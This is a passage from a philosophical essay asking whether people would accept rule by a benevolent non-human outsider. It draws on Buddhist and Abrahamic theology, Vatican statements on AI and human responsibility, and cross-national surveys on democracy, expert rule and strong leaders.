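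In *Buddha or Karl Marx*, an essay from the end of his life, Ambedkar rejected even a temporary communist dictatorship for the workers' benefit. He pointed out that the Buddha had refused to appoint a successor and had told the monks to take the Dhamma as their commander. He also said he had learned liberty, equality and fraternity from the Buddha, not the French Revolution. Since he had studied under the American philosopher John Dewey at Columbia University, his views are not independent evidence of what Buddhists would think without Western influence. But his followers had good reason to distrust rule by supposedly superior people, because they had been governed by people who claimed to be superior by birth, a claim the Aggañña Sutta had denied.

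The same texts could be used to support either democracy or dictatorship. *Buddhism and the State* (Brons, 2024) notes that the Burmese opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi used the royal virtues in an essay on democracy in the 1980s. She drew attention to the tenth, which she understood as not opposing the will of the people. Buddhadasa had used the same list to describe a good dictator.

### Monks who denied the self and feared its end

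Buddhist teaching attributes the fear of death to attachment to a "permanent and controlling self" (*On the effectiveness of Buddhist view of life and death*). Parfit likewise reported that his own death seemed less bad after he stopped believing in a deep self. In a psychological study, *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who accept non-self have the attitudes that the doctrine seems to imply. They expected Tibetan monks and nuns to fear death less than other people and to be more generous.

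The researchers asked 520 people how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also asked how far people agreed, from 1 to 7, that a core self stays the same throughout life. Larger groups, including 300 Tibetan monastics, rated reasons for being frightened of dying in a year's time, such as the destruction of the self. Some participants also imagined having six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could keep the dose or let it go to a stranger, who would gain between a month and more than five years.

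| | Tibetan monastics | Lay Tibetans | Bhutanese | Indian Hindus | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Similarity to future self (0–100)** | 6.1 | 49.0 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 78.7 |
| **Belief in a core self (1–7)** | 1.71 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 5.38 | 5.45 |
| **Fear of the self's destruction (1–7)** | 5.74 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 3.27 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) |
| **Always kept the medicine** | 72.1% | not asked | not asked | 34.3% | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (non-religious) |

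The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than anyone else, and every one of them gave 0 for how similar they would be to themselves in five years. Yet they feared the destruction of the self far more than any other group and were much less willing to give up the medicine. They knew their tradition expected less fear. When 30 senior Buddhist scholars answered as a good Buddhist should, they averaged only 2.23 for this fear. Among the monastics themselves, 95 per cent said they used the thought that no self lasts to cope with death. So did 67 per cent of the Hindus, although their religion teaches that the soul is permanent. This suggests that some people choose any reassuring statement on a list.

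Nichols and colleagues think the monastics still felt that they were the same people who had lived through the events they remembered. They give the example of the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who wrote of being overcome with grief when he found his mother's bones. Buddhists distinguish a belief in the self learned from philosophy, which arguments can remove, from an instinctive sense of self, which only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. Alternatively, Tibetans may deliberately cultivate some fear of death. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study, found that they fear death because they understand it closely, and that they use this fear in their practice. But the monastics' overall fear of death was no higher than most groups', and cultivated fear would not explain why they kept the medicine.

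The results come from one Buddhist tradition, mostly in exile, and the medicine was hypothetical, but they still give us strong reason not to infer people's attitudes from their doctrines. Since monastics who deny the self still want so much to preserve it, we can't assume they would be indifferent to losing control of their future. They might not mind, though, because the fear of death may be much more deeply rooted than any wish to govern. To find out, a survey would have to ask them about the outsider.

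A Buddhist could also deny that the monastics' fear deserves any weight. If only long meditation removes the instinctive sense of self, people who have heard the arguments but have not meditated are still at an early stage of reflection. Experienced meditators might lose the wish to govern themselves along with the fear of death, or they might keep that wish, as did the Buddha's monks, who continued to hold meetings and vote on motions.

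## Divine providence and human responsibility for history

Most Jews, Christians and Muslims have believed in providence, the idea that God directs history towards his ends. If they are right, humanity already has a wise and good non-human ruler. Believers generally think this is how things should be, so they seem to have already accepted rule by a benevolent outsider. A believer who would refuse rule by aliens or machines needs to explain why God's rule is acceptable when theirs is not.

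One possible explanation is that God governs through human decisions rather than replacing them. Another is that God has a right to rule that no other being could have. Theologians have worked out versions of both, though usually with kings and priests in mind.

### Acting under a God who directs everything

After the Visigoths sacked Rome in 410, some Romans blamed the Christians for abandoning the old gods. Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, replied in *The City of God* that kingdoms rise and fall by God's providence. He thought human wills still have a place in this order because they are among the causes of what people do, and God foreknows them along with everything else. He held that God gave power to both Augustus and Nero, for reasons that may be hidden but are never unjust.

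The remark about Nero weakens the challenge. If God gave power even to him, then God's letting someone rule does not show that the ruler is good or that people should want him. A believer could see both the outsider's arrival and a successful revolt against it as part of God's plan.

John Calvin, the French Protestant reformer, went further in his *Institutes of the Christian Religion* (1559), where he wrote that not a drop of rain falls without God's command. To readers who might conclude that precautions were pointless, he answered that the God who set the limits of our lives has also entrusted us with looking after them, and has enabled us to foresee dangers and find remedies. Calvin also thought human faults made it safer for several people to govern together, so that they could restrain one another. His argument for shared government, like Kant's argument that every human master needs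 a master, gives no reason to refuse a ruler without faults.

In the Bible, God even sends a foreign ruler to help. The Persian king Cyrus conquered Babylon in 539 BC and let the exiled Jews go home. In Isaiah 45, God calls Cyrus his anointed, a title for Israel's own kings, although Cyrus does not know him. The chapter compares anyone who quarrels with his maker to clay that questions the potter, and some scholars read this as a reply to exiles who objected to a foreign deliverer. Cyrus is a good precedent for accepting outside help, but he was human, and he sent the exiles back to rebuild their own temple and city, though still under Persian rule.

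Thomas Aquinas, the most influential Catholic theologian of the Middle Ages, explained in his *Summa Theologiae* why God leaves creatures anything to do. He separated God's plan for the world, which God makes alone, from its execution, which God shares with creatures. In his view, God shares the work out of the abundance of his goodness, so that creatures too have "the dignity of causality", and not because he needs their help. Aquinas compared God to a teacher who wants his pupils to become teachers themselves. He thought humans have a larger share in providence than animals do, because they can use reason to provide for themselves and for others.

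Aquinas describes a ruler with unlimited power who has no practical need for anyone else to act, but lets creatures act because it is good for them to bring things about. An outsider who followed this example would leave most of the work to people but might still control the plan, because creatures in Aquinas's account carry out God's purposes and do not set the direction.

Aquinas also thought that an effect comes wholly from God and wholly from a creature, each acting at a different level, rather than partly from each, as when two people carry a table. A believer can therefore hold that Parliament abolished the British slave trade and that God brought this about. The outsider acts at the same level as Parliament, so if the outsider makes the decision, Parliament does not. For anyone who accepts the theology, Aquinas's view is the best reply to the challenge, because it means God's rule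 takes no decision away from people. Critics have long doubted that an action can come wholly from God and still be up to the person who does it.

Muslim theologians had the same dispute. The Mu'tazila, an early school that stressed God's justice, held that people create their own acts, because God would be unjust to punish them for acts he had made. Al-Ash'ari, a tenth-century theologian in Iraq who had left the school, answered that God creates everything, including human acts, but that people "acquire" an act through a power God creates in them as they perform it. In support, he pointed to the difference people feel between shivering with a fever and walking. Other theologians found the idea so elusive that "subtler than al-Ash'ari's acquisition" became a common expression for something obscure.

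On al-Ash'ari's view, creatures lack the dignity that Aquinas prized, because they don't create anything. But the outsider wouldn't create anything either, so this doctrine, like the Buddhist argument that nobody is really an author, doesn't settle whether humans or the outsider should decide. People are also still answerable for the acts they acquire, so they can't excuse themselves by saying that God did it.

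### When the angels were available

In the Qur'an (2:30), God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa*, a deputy or successor, on the earth. The angels ask why he would choose someone who will spread corruption and shed blood, when they praise him constantly. God replies that he knows what they do not. He teaches Adam the names of all things, which the angels can't recite, and tells the angels to bow to Adam.

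This is probably the closest match in scripture to the benevolent outsider case. The angels are non-human and better behaved than people, and they correctly predict that humans will kill one another, but God still gives the role to a human. Belief in angels is also a fairer test than belief in God, because angels, like the outsider, are limited creatures.

But the verse does not clearly put humans in charge of history. Some early commentators thought *khalifa* meant that Adam's descendants would succeed earlier inhabitants of the earth or one another. Others took Adam to be God's deputy in judging between people. The angels also never ask to govern, so God is not turning down an offer from them.

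Christians gave angels a similarly limited role. Aquinas thought that angels guard people and can influence them, but that only God can move a person's will from within, so an angel has to persuade. According to the New Testament's Letter to the Hebrews, God has not put the world to come under angels.

The Jewish story that deals most directly with whether God or people decide is in the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and debate (Bava Metzia 59b). Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other sages over whether a certain kind of oven can become ritually impure. When his arguments fail, he calls for miracles. A carob tree moves a hundred cubits, a stream runs backwards, and the walls of the study house begin to lean. Finally, a voice from heaven declares that the law always agrees with Rabbi Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua responds by quoting Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah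 explains that God already gave the Torah at Mount Sinai, including the instruction to follow the majority. Someone later asks the prophet Elijah how God reacted, and Elijah answers that God laughed and said his children had defeated him.

Nobody in the story claims that the voice is mistaken. The sages have the right answer from a source they trust completely and still treat the decision as theirs, which goes further than distrusting bad rulers.

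The rabbis had other reasons, though. Their leader, Rabban Gamliel, later says that he excluded Eliezer so that disputes would not multiply in Israel, a practical concern about having one law. Rabbis also did not always reject heavenly intervention, since another passage (Eruvin 13b) reports that a heavenly voice settled a long dispute in favour of the school of Hillel. The verse that Jeremiah quotes about the majority actually warns against following a majority into wrongdoing. And a small group of scholars makes the decision, interpreting a law that God gave them. The story supports human authority to apply the law, but not to choose humanity's goals.

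### From trust to self-making

Modern Muslims and Catholics have drawn more ambitious conclusions from their scriptures. Muslim reformers often cite Qur'an 13:11 as a call to action. It says that God does not change the condition of a people until they change what is in themselves. Al-Tabari, the leading early commentator, understood it to mean that God doesn't punish people by taking away their well-being until they do wrong. The end of the verse supports his reading, since it warns that nobody can turn back the harm God intends for a people.

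Muhammad Iqbal, a poet and philosopher from Lahore, developed the reformers' reading in *The Reconstruction of Religious Thought in Islam* (1930). He thought that people help to shape their own destiny and that of the universe, and that God becomes their co-worker if they take the initiative. In his view, God freely chose to limit his own power by creating beings who act in ways that nobody can foresee. Muslims believe that Muhammad was the last prophet, and Iqbal took this to mean that life "cannot for ever be kept in leading strings" and that people must eventually rely on their own resources.

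If Iqbal was right, God stopped giving new instructions so that humanity could grow up, and an outsider who took over, however kind, would be undoing this. Iqbal comes closer than any of the earlier writers to saying that self-authorship is good for its own sake. He treats it as the purpose of revelation rather than a revolt against God, which is hard to fit with Blumenberg's idea that self-assertion filled the gap left by providence. But Iqbal had studied philosophy at Cambridge and taken a doctorate in Munich, and he drew on European thinkers such as Henri Bergson. Kant had also used Iqbal's image of leading strings when he urged people to think for themselves. So Iqbal shows that a Muslim can hold this value for Islamic reasons, but he isn't a source for it independent of European thought.

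The Catholic Church reached a similar position at the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of its bishops from 1962 to 1965. *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), the council's statement on the modern world, teaches that human achievements do not compete with God's power and that human responsibility grows with human power (section 34). People should judge what they do by whether it serves the genuine good of humanity (section 35). Section 36 states that societies have their own laws and values, which people must discover and put in order, but rejects the idea that they can do so without reference to God. The bishops observe in section 55 that more and more people know they are "the authors and the artisans" of their community's culture. They welcome this as a new humanism, which defines people above all by their responsibility to one another and to history.

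This differed greatly from Pius IX's stance on progress a century earlier. The bishops who approved *Gaudium et Spes*, by 2,307 votes to 75, came from every inhabited continent. But they belonged to one church with one set of teachings, so their votes don't count as agreement among separate cultures. They had probably both thought harder about Genesis and adapted to a world in which most educated people already believed in progress.

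### God's sole rule and the people's trust

Abul A'la Mawdudi, who founded the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami in British India in 1941, argued that God alone is sovereign but that believers could still govern themselves within God's law. In his view, only God may make law, and no parliament can change what God has laid down. But he also thought that God had made every believer his deputy, so believers should choose their ruler and could remove him. Where God had given no explicit ruling, Muslims could legislate through consultation. Mawdudi called this system "theo-democracy".

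The Egyptian writer Sayyid Qutb gave God's sovereignty a more radical meaning in *Milestones* (1964). He argued that when some people make laws for others, they make those others their slaves, and that people are free only when God alone commands them. In support, he cited a report that Muhammad told a former Christian that people worship their priests if they let priests decide what is lawful.

Qutb's complaint about human masters resembles Pettit's image of the horse and rider, but his remedy is very different. Republicans want the people to control whoever governs them, while Qutb wanted everyone to obey God, whom they could never control. His argument would rule out government by an outsider that made its own laws, but not clearly by one that enforced God's law more faithfully than human judges do.

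The idea that God has entrusted the earth to people would also rule out that outsider. In *The Caliphate of Man* (2019), the political theorist Andrew March describes how modern Islamic thinkers turned this idea into a theory of popular sovereignty. On their reading, God made the whole Muslim community his deputy, and rulers and scholars are only its agents. March includes Mawdudi and Qutb in this history, but his main example is the Tunisian Islamist leader Rached Ghannouchi, who gave the people a much larger part in interpreting and applying divine law than they did. The three therefore disagree less about whether God is sovereign than about how much he has left for people to decide.

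March regards the theory as a modern invention, since medieval jurists had mostly divided authority between rulers and scholars. He also sees a tension in it, because the people can be sovereign under God's law only if they already agree on what that law is and want to live by it. Tunisians did not agree on this after the 2011 revolution, and Ghannouchi's party had to share power with secular opponents. In 2016 the party announced that it was leaving political Islam behind.

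Another difficulty is deciding who counts as the people. Adam is everyone's ancestor, so the Qur'anic story can support a trust held by all humanity. But Mawdudi limited the trust to believers and would have kept non-Muslims out of the highest offices. In 1949 Pakistan's Constituent Assembly declared that sovereignty over the universe belongs to God alone, and that he had delegated authority to the state through its people as a sacred trust. Non-Muslim members objected, partly because they feared what rulers might do in God's name.

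### Why another ruler could not simply take God's place

Believers usually give several reasons for obeying God, and only some of them would apply to a benevolent outsider. One is that God made us. John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people are God's workmanship and therefore his property, so nobody can give another person absolute power over his life, because it isn't his to give. By the same reasoning, humanity could not hand itself over to the outsider permanently, even if everyone voted for it. The weak point is the assumption that making something means owning it. Locke had to explain why parents don't own their children, and he replied that they do not design or even understand what they produce.

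God's perfect goodness is a weaker reason for accepting his authority but not a benevolent outsider's. Believers hold that God's goodness cannot fail, whereas any creature's might, but in the benevolent outsider case the outsider's goodness does not fail. People who obey God only because he knows best therefore have some reason to obey anyone who knows better than they do. Some theists deny that even God has authority simply because he is perfect. The philosopher Mark Murphy argued in *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002) that people come under God's authority by submitting to it, though they have very strong reasons to do so. Believers could take the same view of the outsider, but they would find it hard to argue that people have equally strong reasons to submit to its authority.

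In Aquinas's view, God is also humanity's final end, because no created thing can fully satisfy people and complete happiness lies in seeing God. An outsider could not offer that, but neither could the Roman emperors, and Christians obeyed them. This reason limits what anyone should hope for from the outsider, but it does not rule out letting the outsider run the economy and plan cities.

The argument that God assigned the task to humans is more useful to believers who want to refuse an outsider's rule. In Genesis 1:28, God tells humans to fill the earth and govern it. In Qur'an 33:72, the heavens, the earth and the mountains decline a trust that God offers them, and humans accept it. A trustee can take advice but may not give the trust away, even to someone who would manage it better. On this view, self-determination is more a duty than a right, and people who welcomed an outsider's rule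 would be failing in that duty even if they were happier afterwards.

Castoriadis would call this heteronomy, since people govern themselves because God told them to. It also makes the value of self-government depend on God's decision. If God had chosen the angels instead, these believers would not object. They would also have to consider an outsider's claim to bring new instructions from God, although most Muslims would reject it at once because they expect no prophet after Muhammad. This is less of a problem for Aquinas, who thought God shared his work because being a cause is itself good for creatures. That would be true whatever God had commanded.

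### Idols, tools and responsibility

Catholic leaders have recently applied these ideas to AI. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note issued by two Vatican departments and approved by Pope Francis, repeats the teaching that people collaborate with God in perfecting creation, including through science and technology. But it warns that humanity is increasingly ceding control of the world's resources to machines, and that some people may turn to AI as an "Other" greater than themselves, with which to share their responsibilities. The note calls it idolatry to put something humans have made in God's place, and says that people who do this really worship humanity and end up enslaved to their own work.

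The charge of idolatry fits an AI ruler in one respect, because humans would have made it. Locke's argument therefore counts against obeying it. But people can obey a ruler without worshipping it, as Christians did with emperors, unless they accept Qutb's view that letting anyone but God make the law is already worship. Williams's aliens would not be idols in the note's sense, since nobody made them.

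The Vatican note relies more on responsibility. It maintains that only humans are moral agents, able to decide freely and accept the consequences, so they must bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI. It quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". Because the argument depends on the claim that machines are not moral agents, it would not apply to wise aliens with consciences, or to an AI that turned out to have one.

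Francis's successor, Leo XIV, has kept to this approach. *'Máquinas são ferramentas, não pessoas', diz papa Leão XIV* (2026), from the Brazilian newspaper O Dia, reports that in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) he called for people to "disarm" AI so that it does not dominate human beings. In October 2026 he told AI researchers at the Vatican that the future of AI is not predetermined, and that humans have a responsibility to guide its uses, change them and reject them when necessary. He opposed granting AI systems legal personhood because it "risks obscuring human responsibility", as quoted in *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from the newsletter Letters from Leo. He does not object to technology as such, and according to Letters from Leo, he had earlier described innovation as a possible way of taking part in God's act of creation.

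Leo believes in providence but does not leave the outcome to God. On a flight from France in September 2026, he said of an AI catastrophe that "we can't just sit back", as Dulle reported in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* (2026). Calvin gave the same answer to people who saw no point in precautions. In the October address, Leo said the most urgent need was for international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice. The Associated Press report *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* quotes his call for independent oversight so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI.

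None of these statements is about a machine that governs well. Leo and the Vatican departments were thinking about chatbots, weapons and powerful companies, and much of what they fear is harm, which the benevolent outsider case excludes. But *Antiqua et Nova* also appeals to subsidiarity, a Catholic principle that would apply even to a good ruler. Pius XI stated it in 1931, writing that it is wrong to take from individuals what they can do by their own effort and give it to the community, or to take from smaller groups what they can do and give it to larger ones. He was writing about states and their citizens, but under the same principle an outsider could step in when humanity could not cope, and would have to leave people the decisions they are able to make, even if the outsider would decide better.

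## Surveys and votes on who should rule

Since the 1990s, survey organisations have asked people in more than a hundred countries who should govern them. Large majorities almost everywhere say they want democracy, but many of the same people would also welcome rule by experts or a strong leader.

### Democracy, experts and strong leaders

In 2023 the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked more than 30,000 adults in 24 countries whether each of five systems would be a good way to govern their country. *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports the results.

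| System | Median share calling it good | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Elected representatives decide what becomes law | 77% | A majority in every country |
| Citizens vote directly on major issues | 70% | Lowest in Sweden (49%) |
| Experts decide, instead of elected officials | 58% | From about 40% in Brazil, France and Israel to 82% in India |
| A strong leader decides without interference from parliament or the courts | 26% | Highest in India (67%) |
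| The military rules | 15% | At least 80% call it bad in North America, Europe, Australia, Israel and South Korea |

Expert rule is the closest of the five to the benevolent rule Mencius had in mind, because Pew described the experts as doing what they think is best for the country. Support for expert rule has grown in most countries since 2017. It rose from 65 to 82 per cent in India and from 53 to 73 per cent in Mexico, according to Re: Russia. Pew suggests that the pandemic may explain some of the growth. People who favour expert rule because experts know more would have little reason to object to rule by a non-human who knew even more. But Pew did not say whether voters could dismiss the experts, and some respondents may have been thinking of bodies such as health agencies.

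Many respondents must have approved of systems that seem incompatible. If 82 per cent of Indians like expert rule and 67 per cent like a strong leader, at least 49 per cent like both, and most Indians also like elected representatives. In Mexico, support for a strong leader rose by 23 percentage points between 2017 and 2023, and support for democracy also rose, the Daily Journal reported. *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America* (Americas Quarterly, 2026) describes the same combination across the region.

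One explanation is that people who call a system good may not want to live under it. Pew Research Center (2024) found that support for a strong leader, military rule or both ranged from 85 per cent in India to 8 per cent in Sweden. But when Pew asked people to suggest, in their own words, how to improve their democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it with something undemocratic. The share reached 1 per cent only in Greece, Israel and Spain.

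People can also be unhappy with their leaders and still want to choose who leads them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (2026), a median of 54 per cent across 16 high-income countries were dissatisfied with their democracy. But satisfaction in South Korea rose from 28 to 61 per cent in a year, after one president was impeached and another was elected.

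The World Values Survey, which academics have run in waves since 1981, covers many more countries. Respondents rate several systems of government as very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad. One system, as recorded in the Swedish research database QoG, is "having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Pew's question describes a strong leader who is free of parliament and the courts, but it doesn't mention elections. An Indian who wants a powerful prime minister, and expects to vote on him again in five years, could therefore approve of Pew's leader and reject the World Values Survey's.

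More than two-fifths of respondents in a recent survey wave favoured a strong leader, nearly a quarter favoured army rule, and only about a tenth called democracy bad, according to an analysis by The Economist in Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world*. Another article on the site, *World Values Survey confirms democracy's long-term, but fragile appeal*, cites a figure of 52 per cent for a strong leader, up from 38 per cent in 2009. Worldwide averages like these depend heavily on which countries took part and how each is weighted, so comparisons within a country are safer. The World Values Survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and is planned to finish in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page.

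These answers don't divide the West neatly from everyone else. Miller (2016), in *American Values, Democracy, and the 'Strong Leader' Problem*, found that Americans were more receptive to a strong leader than people in similar democracies. In Pew's data, people in richer countries were less likely to favour one, as were people with more money or education within many countries. But Pew interviewed people by phone in most of the rich countries and face to face in most of the poorer ones. Some of the difference between countries could come from the interview method, if people are more likely to agree with an interviewer who is in their home.

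### What people mean by democracy

People who call democracy good may mean something other than elections. In *Democracy Misunderstood*, Welzel and Kirsch (2017) examined answers that about 75,000 people in 60 countries gave in the sixth wave of the World Values Survey. Respondents rated possible features of democracy from 1 (not essential) to 10 (essential). Some features were liberal, such as choosing leaders in free elections. Three were authoritarian: religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws, the army takes over when the government is incompetent, and people obey their rulers.

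Welzel and Kirsch averaged the authoritarian items and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1. Country averages ranged from 0.16 in Germany and Sweden to 0.85 in Egypt and Pakistan. Most people everywhere endorsed the liberal features, but more than a fifth of respondents scored above 0.6 on both the liberal and the authoritarian items. People who endorsed the liberal features tended to reject the authoritarian ones in Japan (a correlation of –0.41) but tended to endorse them in India (+0.45).

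A second fault in such data is that the same questions may not measure the same thing in every country. A high score for free elections usually goes with rejecting unchecked power in Japan, but not in India. This may be because people in India see no conflict between free elections and unchecked power, or because some respondents give high ratings to whatever the interviewer reads out. Ranking the two countries by support for free elections would hide this difference.

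Welzel and Kirsch call the authoritarian answers misunderstandings, and argue that education, access to information and a belief in personal freedom protect people from them. Their reading is convincing for army rule, which contradicts almost any idea of people governing themselves, but less so for obedience, which respondents rated much higher than the other two. Someone who says that people in a democracy obey their rulers may only mean that they obey laws made by a government they elected.

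People may also use the word "democracy" for a government that looks after them. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026), over two-thirds of people around the world consider democracy very important for their own country, but in most countries respondents named better living standards and well-being as its main purpose. They might lose little of what they care about if the benevolent outsider provided these things, though they may also value democracy for other reasons.

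### Guardianship in East Asia

In its second wave of surveys, the Asian Barometer, a network of survey teams that began work in 2001, asked people which of four things was most essential to democracy: changing the government through elections, freedom to criticise those in power, a small gap between rich and poor, or basic necessities for everyone. Many people in democracies, as well as in mainland China, chose one of the last two.

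The political scientists Tianjian Shi and Jie Lu argued in *The Shadow of Confucianism* (2010) that many East Asians who say they support democracy are thinking of minben, which emphasizes how well wise guardians do their job. A person who understands democracy this way could sincerely support both democracy and one-party rule. Doh Chull Shin, in *Confucianism and Democratization in East Asia* (2012), called a similar ideal "paternalistic meritocracy", in which able and virtuous leaders care for the people as parents care for their children. He studied China, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam, and argued that attachment to this ideal keeps many people from fully embracing liberal democracy, even if they like democracy in general.

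One Asian Barometer statement, that people can let morally upright political leaders decide everything, comes close to describing benevolent rule. In later waves, respondents also had to choose between opposing statements. In one pair, the government is either an employee whom the people should tell what to do or a parent who should decide what is good for them. In another, leaders are chosen either in competitive elections or for their virtue and ability without an election. Such pairs are harder to answer carelessly than Pew's questions, because respondents can't approve of both options. Shin and Hannah June Kim concluded from the third wave that most East Asians wanted some mixture of liberal democracy and authoritarian government.

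Deference does not seem especially Confucian, since the highest scores in Welzel and Kirsch's study came from Egypt and Pakistan, and Pew found the most support for a strong leader in India. Minben may explain how some East Asians justify guardians, but people elsewhere evidently have their own reasons for accepting them.

### Mainland China and Taiwan

Most people in mainland China and Taiwan share a written language, festivals and the Confucian classics, but they have lived under different governments since 1949. Taiwan was also a dictatorship until its rulers lifted martial law in 1987. Its people first elected a president directly in 1996. About three-quarters of voters took part, although China had been firing missiles into the sea near the island. In 2000 they voted out the party that had governed for half a century.

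Taiwan's move to elections is evidence against the claim that a Confucian upbringing makes people content with rule by guardians. The ruling party allowed the elections, and Taiwanese people might have gone on accepting its rule if it had not, but opposition activists had campaigned for elections for decades, and some went to prison for it. Taiwanese voters have since moved power between parties several times and have shown little interest in giving up the vote.

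Shi's *The Cultural Logic of Politics in Mainland China and Taiwan* (2015) uses surveys from both places to study whether people put their own interests before the group's, and whether they see authority as a hierarchy, like that of parent and child, or as a relationship with obligations on both sides. Shi found that these cultural norms had similar effects under both governments. People who saw authority as a hierarchy were more likely to trust the government and to understand democracy as rule for their benefit, even in Taiwan, where nobody would punish them for saying otherwise.

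The best explanation therefore combines culture and regime. People's beliefs about authority affect the kind of government they want, but growing up with the same classics does not determine those beliefs, and a government can change them through schools and the news. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the government, because Taiwan also became rich earlier and was a Japanese colony from 1895 to 1945. But it is good evidence that people with a Confucian heritage can come to insist on choosing their rulers.

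### Answers people are afraid to give

Mainland Chinese may also hide what they think. Political scientists test for this with list experiments, which ask one group of people how many of three harmless statements they agree with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 70 per cent of people must agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own view.

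Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects the results of several list experiments, including one published in 2024 by Carter, Carter and Schick. They ran two online surveys in 2020, with about 2,000 people in each. When asked directly, about 94 per cent said they supported Xi, but the list method put his support at between 65 and 70 per cent. More than 85 per cent agreed directly that China's system of government is best, compared with just over half under the list method. Of the people who said they would not join a protest, only 8 per cent gave fear as the reason when asked directly. The list method suggested that fear kept nearly 40 per cent of all respondents from protesting.

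Other list experiments found smaller gaps. One of the first, which Wenfang Tang ran in face-to-face interviews for the World Values Survey, found trust in the national government only 4 percentage points lower than direct questions did. But interviewers have seen people count statements on their fingers, which reveals their answers. Later experiments listed by Hickel found that between 62 and 77 per cent of people supported national leaders or the central government. Carter, Carter and Schick regard even their own figures as upper limits, because people may worry that the authorities are watching them online.

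These results weaken Welzel and Kirsch's claim that answers from authoritarian countries are as reliable as those from democracies. They reasoned that frightened people would refuse to answer, and found no more refusals in repressive countries. But refusing can look suspicious, so a frightened person may find it safer to give the official answer. Welzel and Kirsch's finding about what people mean by democracy may still hold, since defining a word is less dangerous than judging the Party.

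Carter, Carter and Schick's results also complicate the idea that education makes people reject unchecked authority. In the list experiments, Chinese people with a university education tended to support the government more than those who had left school early. They may have benefited more from its policies or absorbed more of what it teaches. If schooling mainly moves people towards their own country's official ideals, then educated Swedes' preference for democracy is weak evidence of what people would think on reflection.

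Even after this correction, most Chinese people probably supported their government in 2020. But people can support a government they didn't choose and still think they should have a choice.

### Self-direction as a personal value

Asking people what matters in their own lives is less risky than asking about their rulers. In Schwartz and Bardi (2001), *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, people rated more than fifty values as guiding principles, from –1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi grouped most of these values into ten types, including self-direction, which means thinking for oneself and choosing one's own actions.

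Schwartz and Bardi's most representative samples came from 13 countries. Benevolence, meaning care for the people one is close to, ranked first. Self-direction tied for second with universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. Power ranked last. Teachers in 56 countries and students in 54 also ranked self-direction second and power last. Across all samples, 83 per cent had rankings that correlated at 0.8 or higher with the overall pattern. When Schwartz and Bardi weighted every region equally, the order stayed the same for teachers and students.

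Some of the samples were narrow. In the most representative group of samples, China's consisted of 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and South Africa's of 249 employed white people in one town. The teachers and students also had more schooling than most people in their countries. But narrow samples in dozens of countries would be unlikely to produce the same order by accident.

The result makes it hard to claim that only Westerners care about running their own lives. It doesn't show that people want to run humanity's future together, because an outsider could govern humanity and still leave everyone free to choose their own goals. Schwartz and Bardi used "power" to mean wealth and dominance over others, not an equal share in decisions, so people who rank it low may still dislike being governed by someone else.

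### A king who gave up power and a prince who kept it

Voters, unlike survey respondents, have to live with the result. Votes in two small monarchies show how people treat a hereditary ruler they trust.

Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, began handing over power when few of his subjects were asking him to. He gave up control of daily government in 1998, ordered work on a constitution in 2001, and announced in 2005 that the country would elect a parliament. During public consultations on the draft, many people pleaded with him to go on ruling. He replied that a country's fate should not depend on one man who holds power by birth rather than merit, and that a good king might have a bad successor. In 2007 officials held a practice election with imaginary parties named after colours. The party named after yellow, the king's colour, won 46 of the 47 seats.

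The real election followed in March 2008, with a turnout of nearly 80 per cent. Many Bhutanese said they were voting because the king wished it, and in a sense he had imposed self-government on them. They used it to vote out the governing party in each of the next three general elections, although an observer in 2007 could reasonably have concluded that they did not value self-government.

Bhutan therefore shows that people's contentment with a good ruler can be a poor guide to what they will do once they have a choice. It doesn't show that the Bhutanese now value self-government for its own sake. The king argued for self-government as a protection against bad successors, and a benevolent outsider who never died or turned bad would also remove that danger. Not everyone in Bhutan had reason to trust the king. Around 1990 his government's policies drove out about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people,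 most of whom were living in refugee camps in Nepal when Bhutan voted.

In Liechtenstein, a country of about 40,000 people, the prince can veto any law, even one that voters have approved in a referendum. Prince Alois, who carries out the duties of his father Hans-Adam II, said in 2011 that he would veto a proposal to legalise abortion if it passed. Voters narrowly rejected the proposal, but his threat angered some citizens, who started a campaign to end the veto over referendum results. On 1 July 2012, about 76 per cent of voters chose to keep it.

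Liechtenstein's voters had been voting freely for generations, so they had known an alternative. This makes their vote better evidence of a considered preference than Bhutan's reluctance before 2008. But they may not have judged the veto only on its merits. Alois had warned that his family would withdraw from politics if the vote went against it, and many people associated the country's wealth and stability with the monarchy. Some may have expected him to use the veto rarely.

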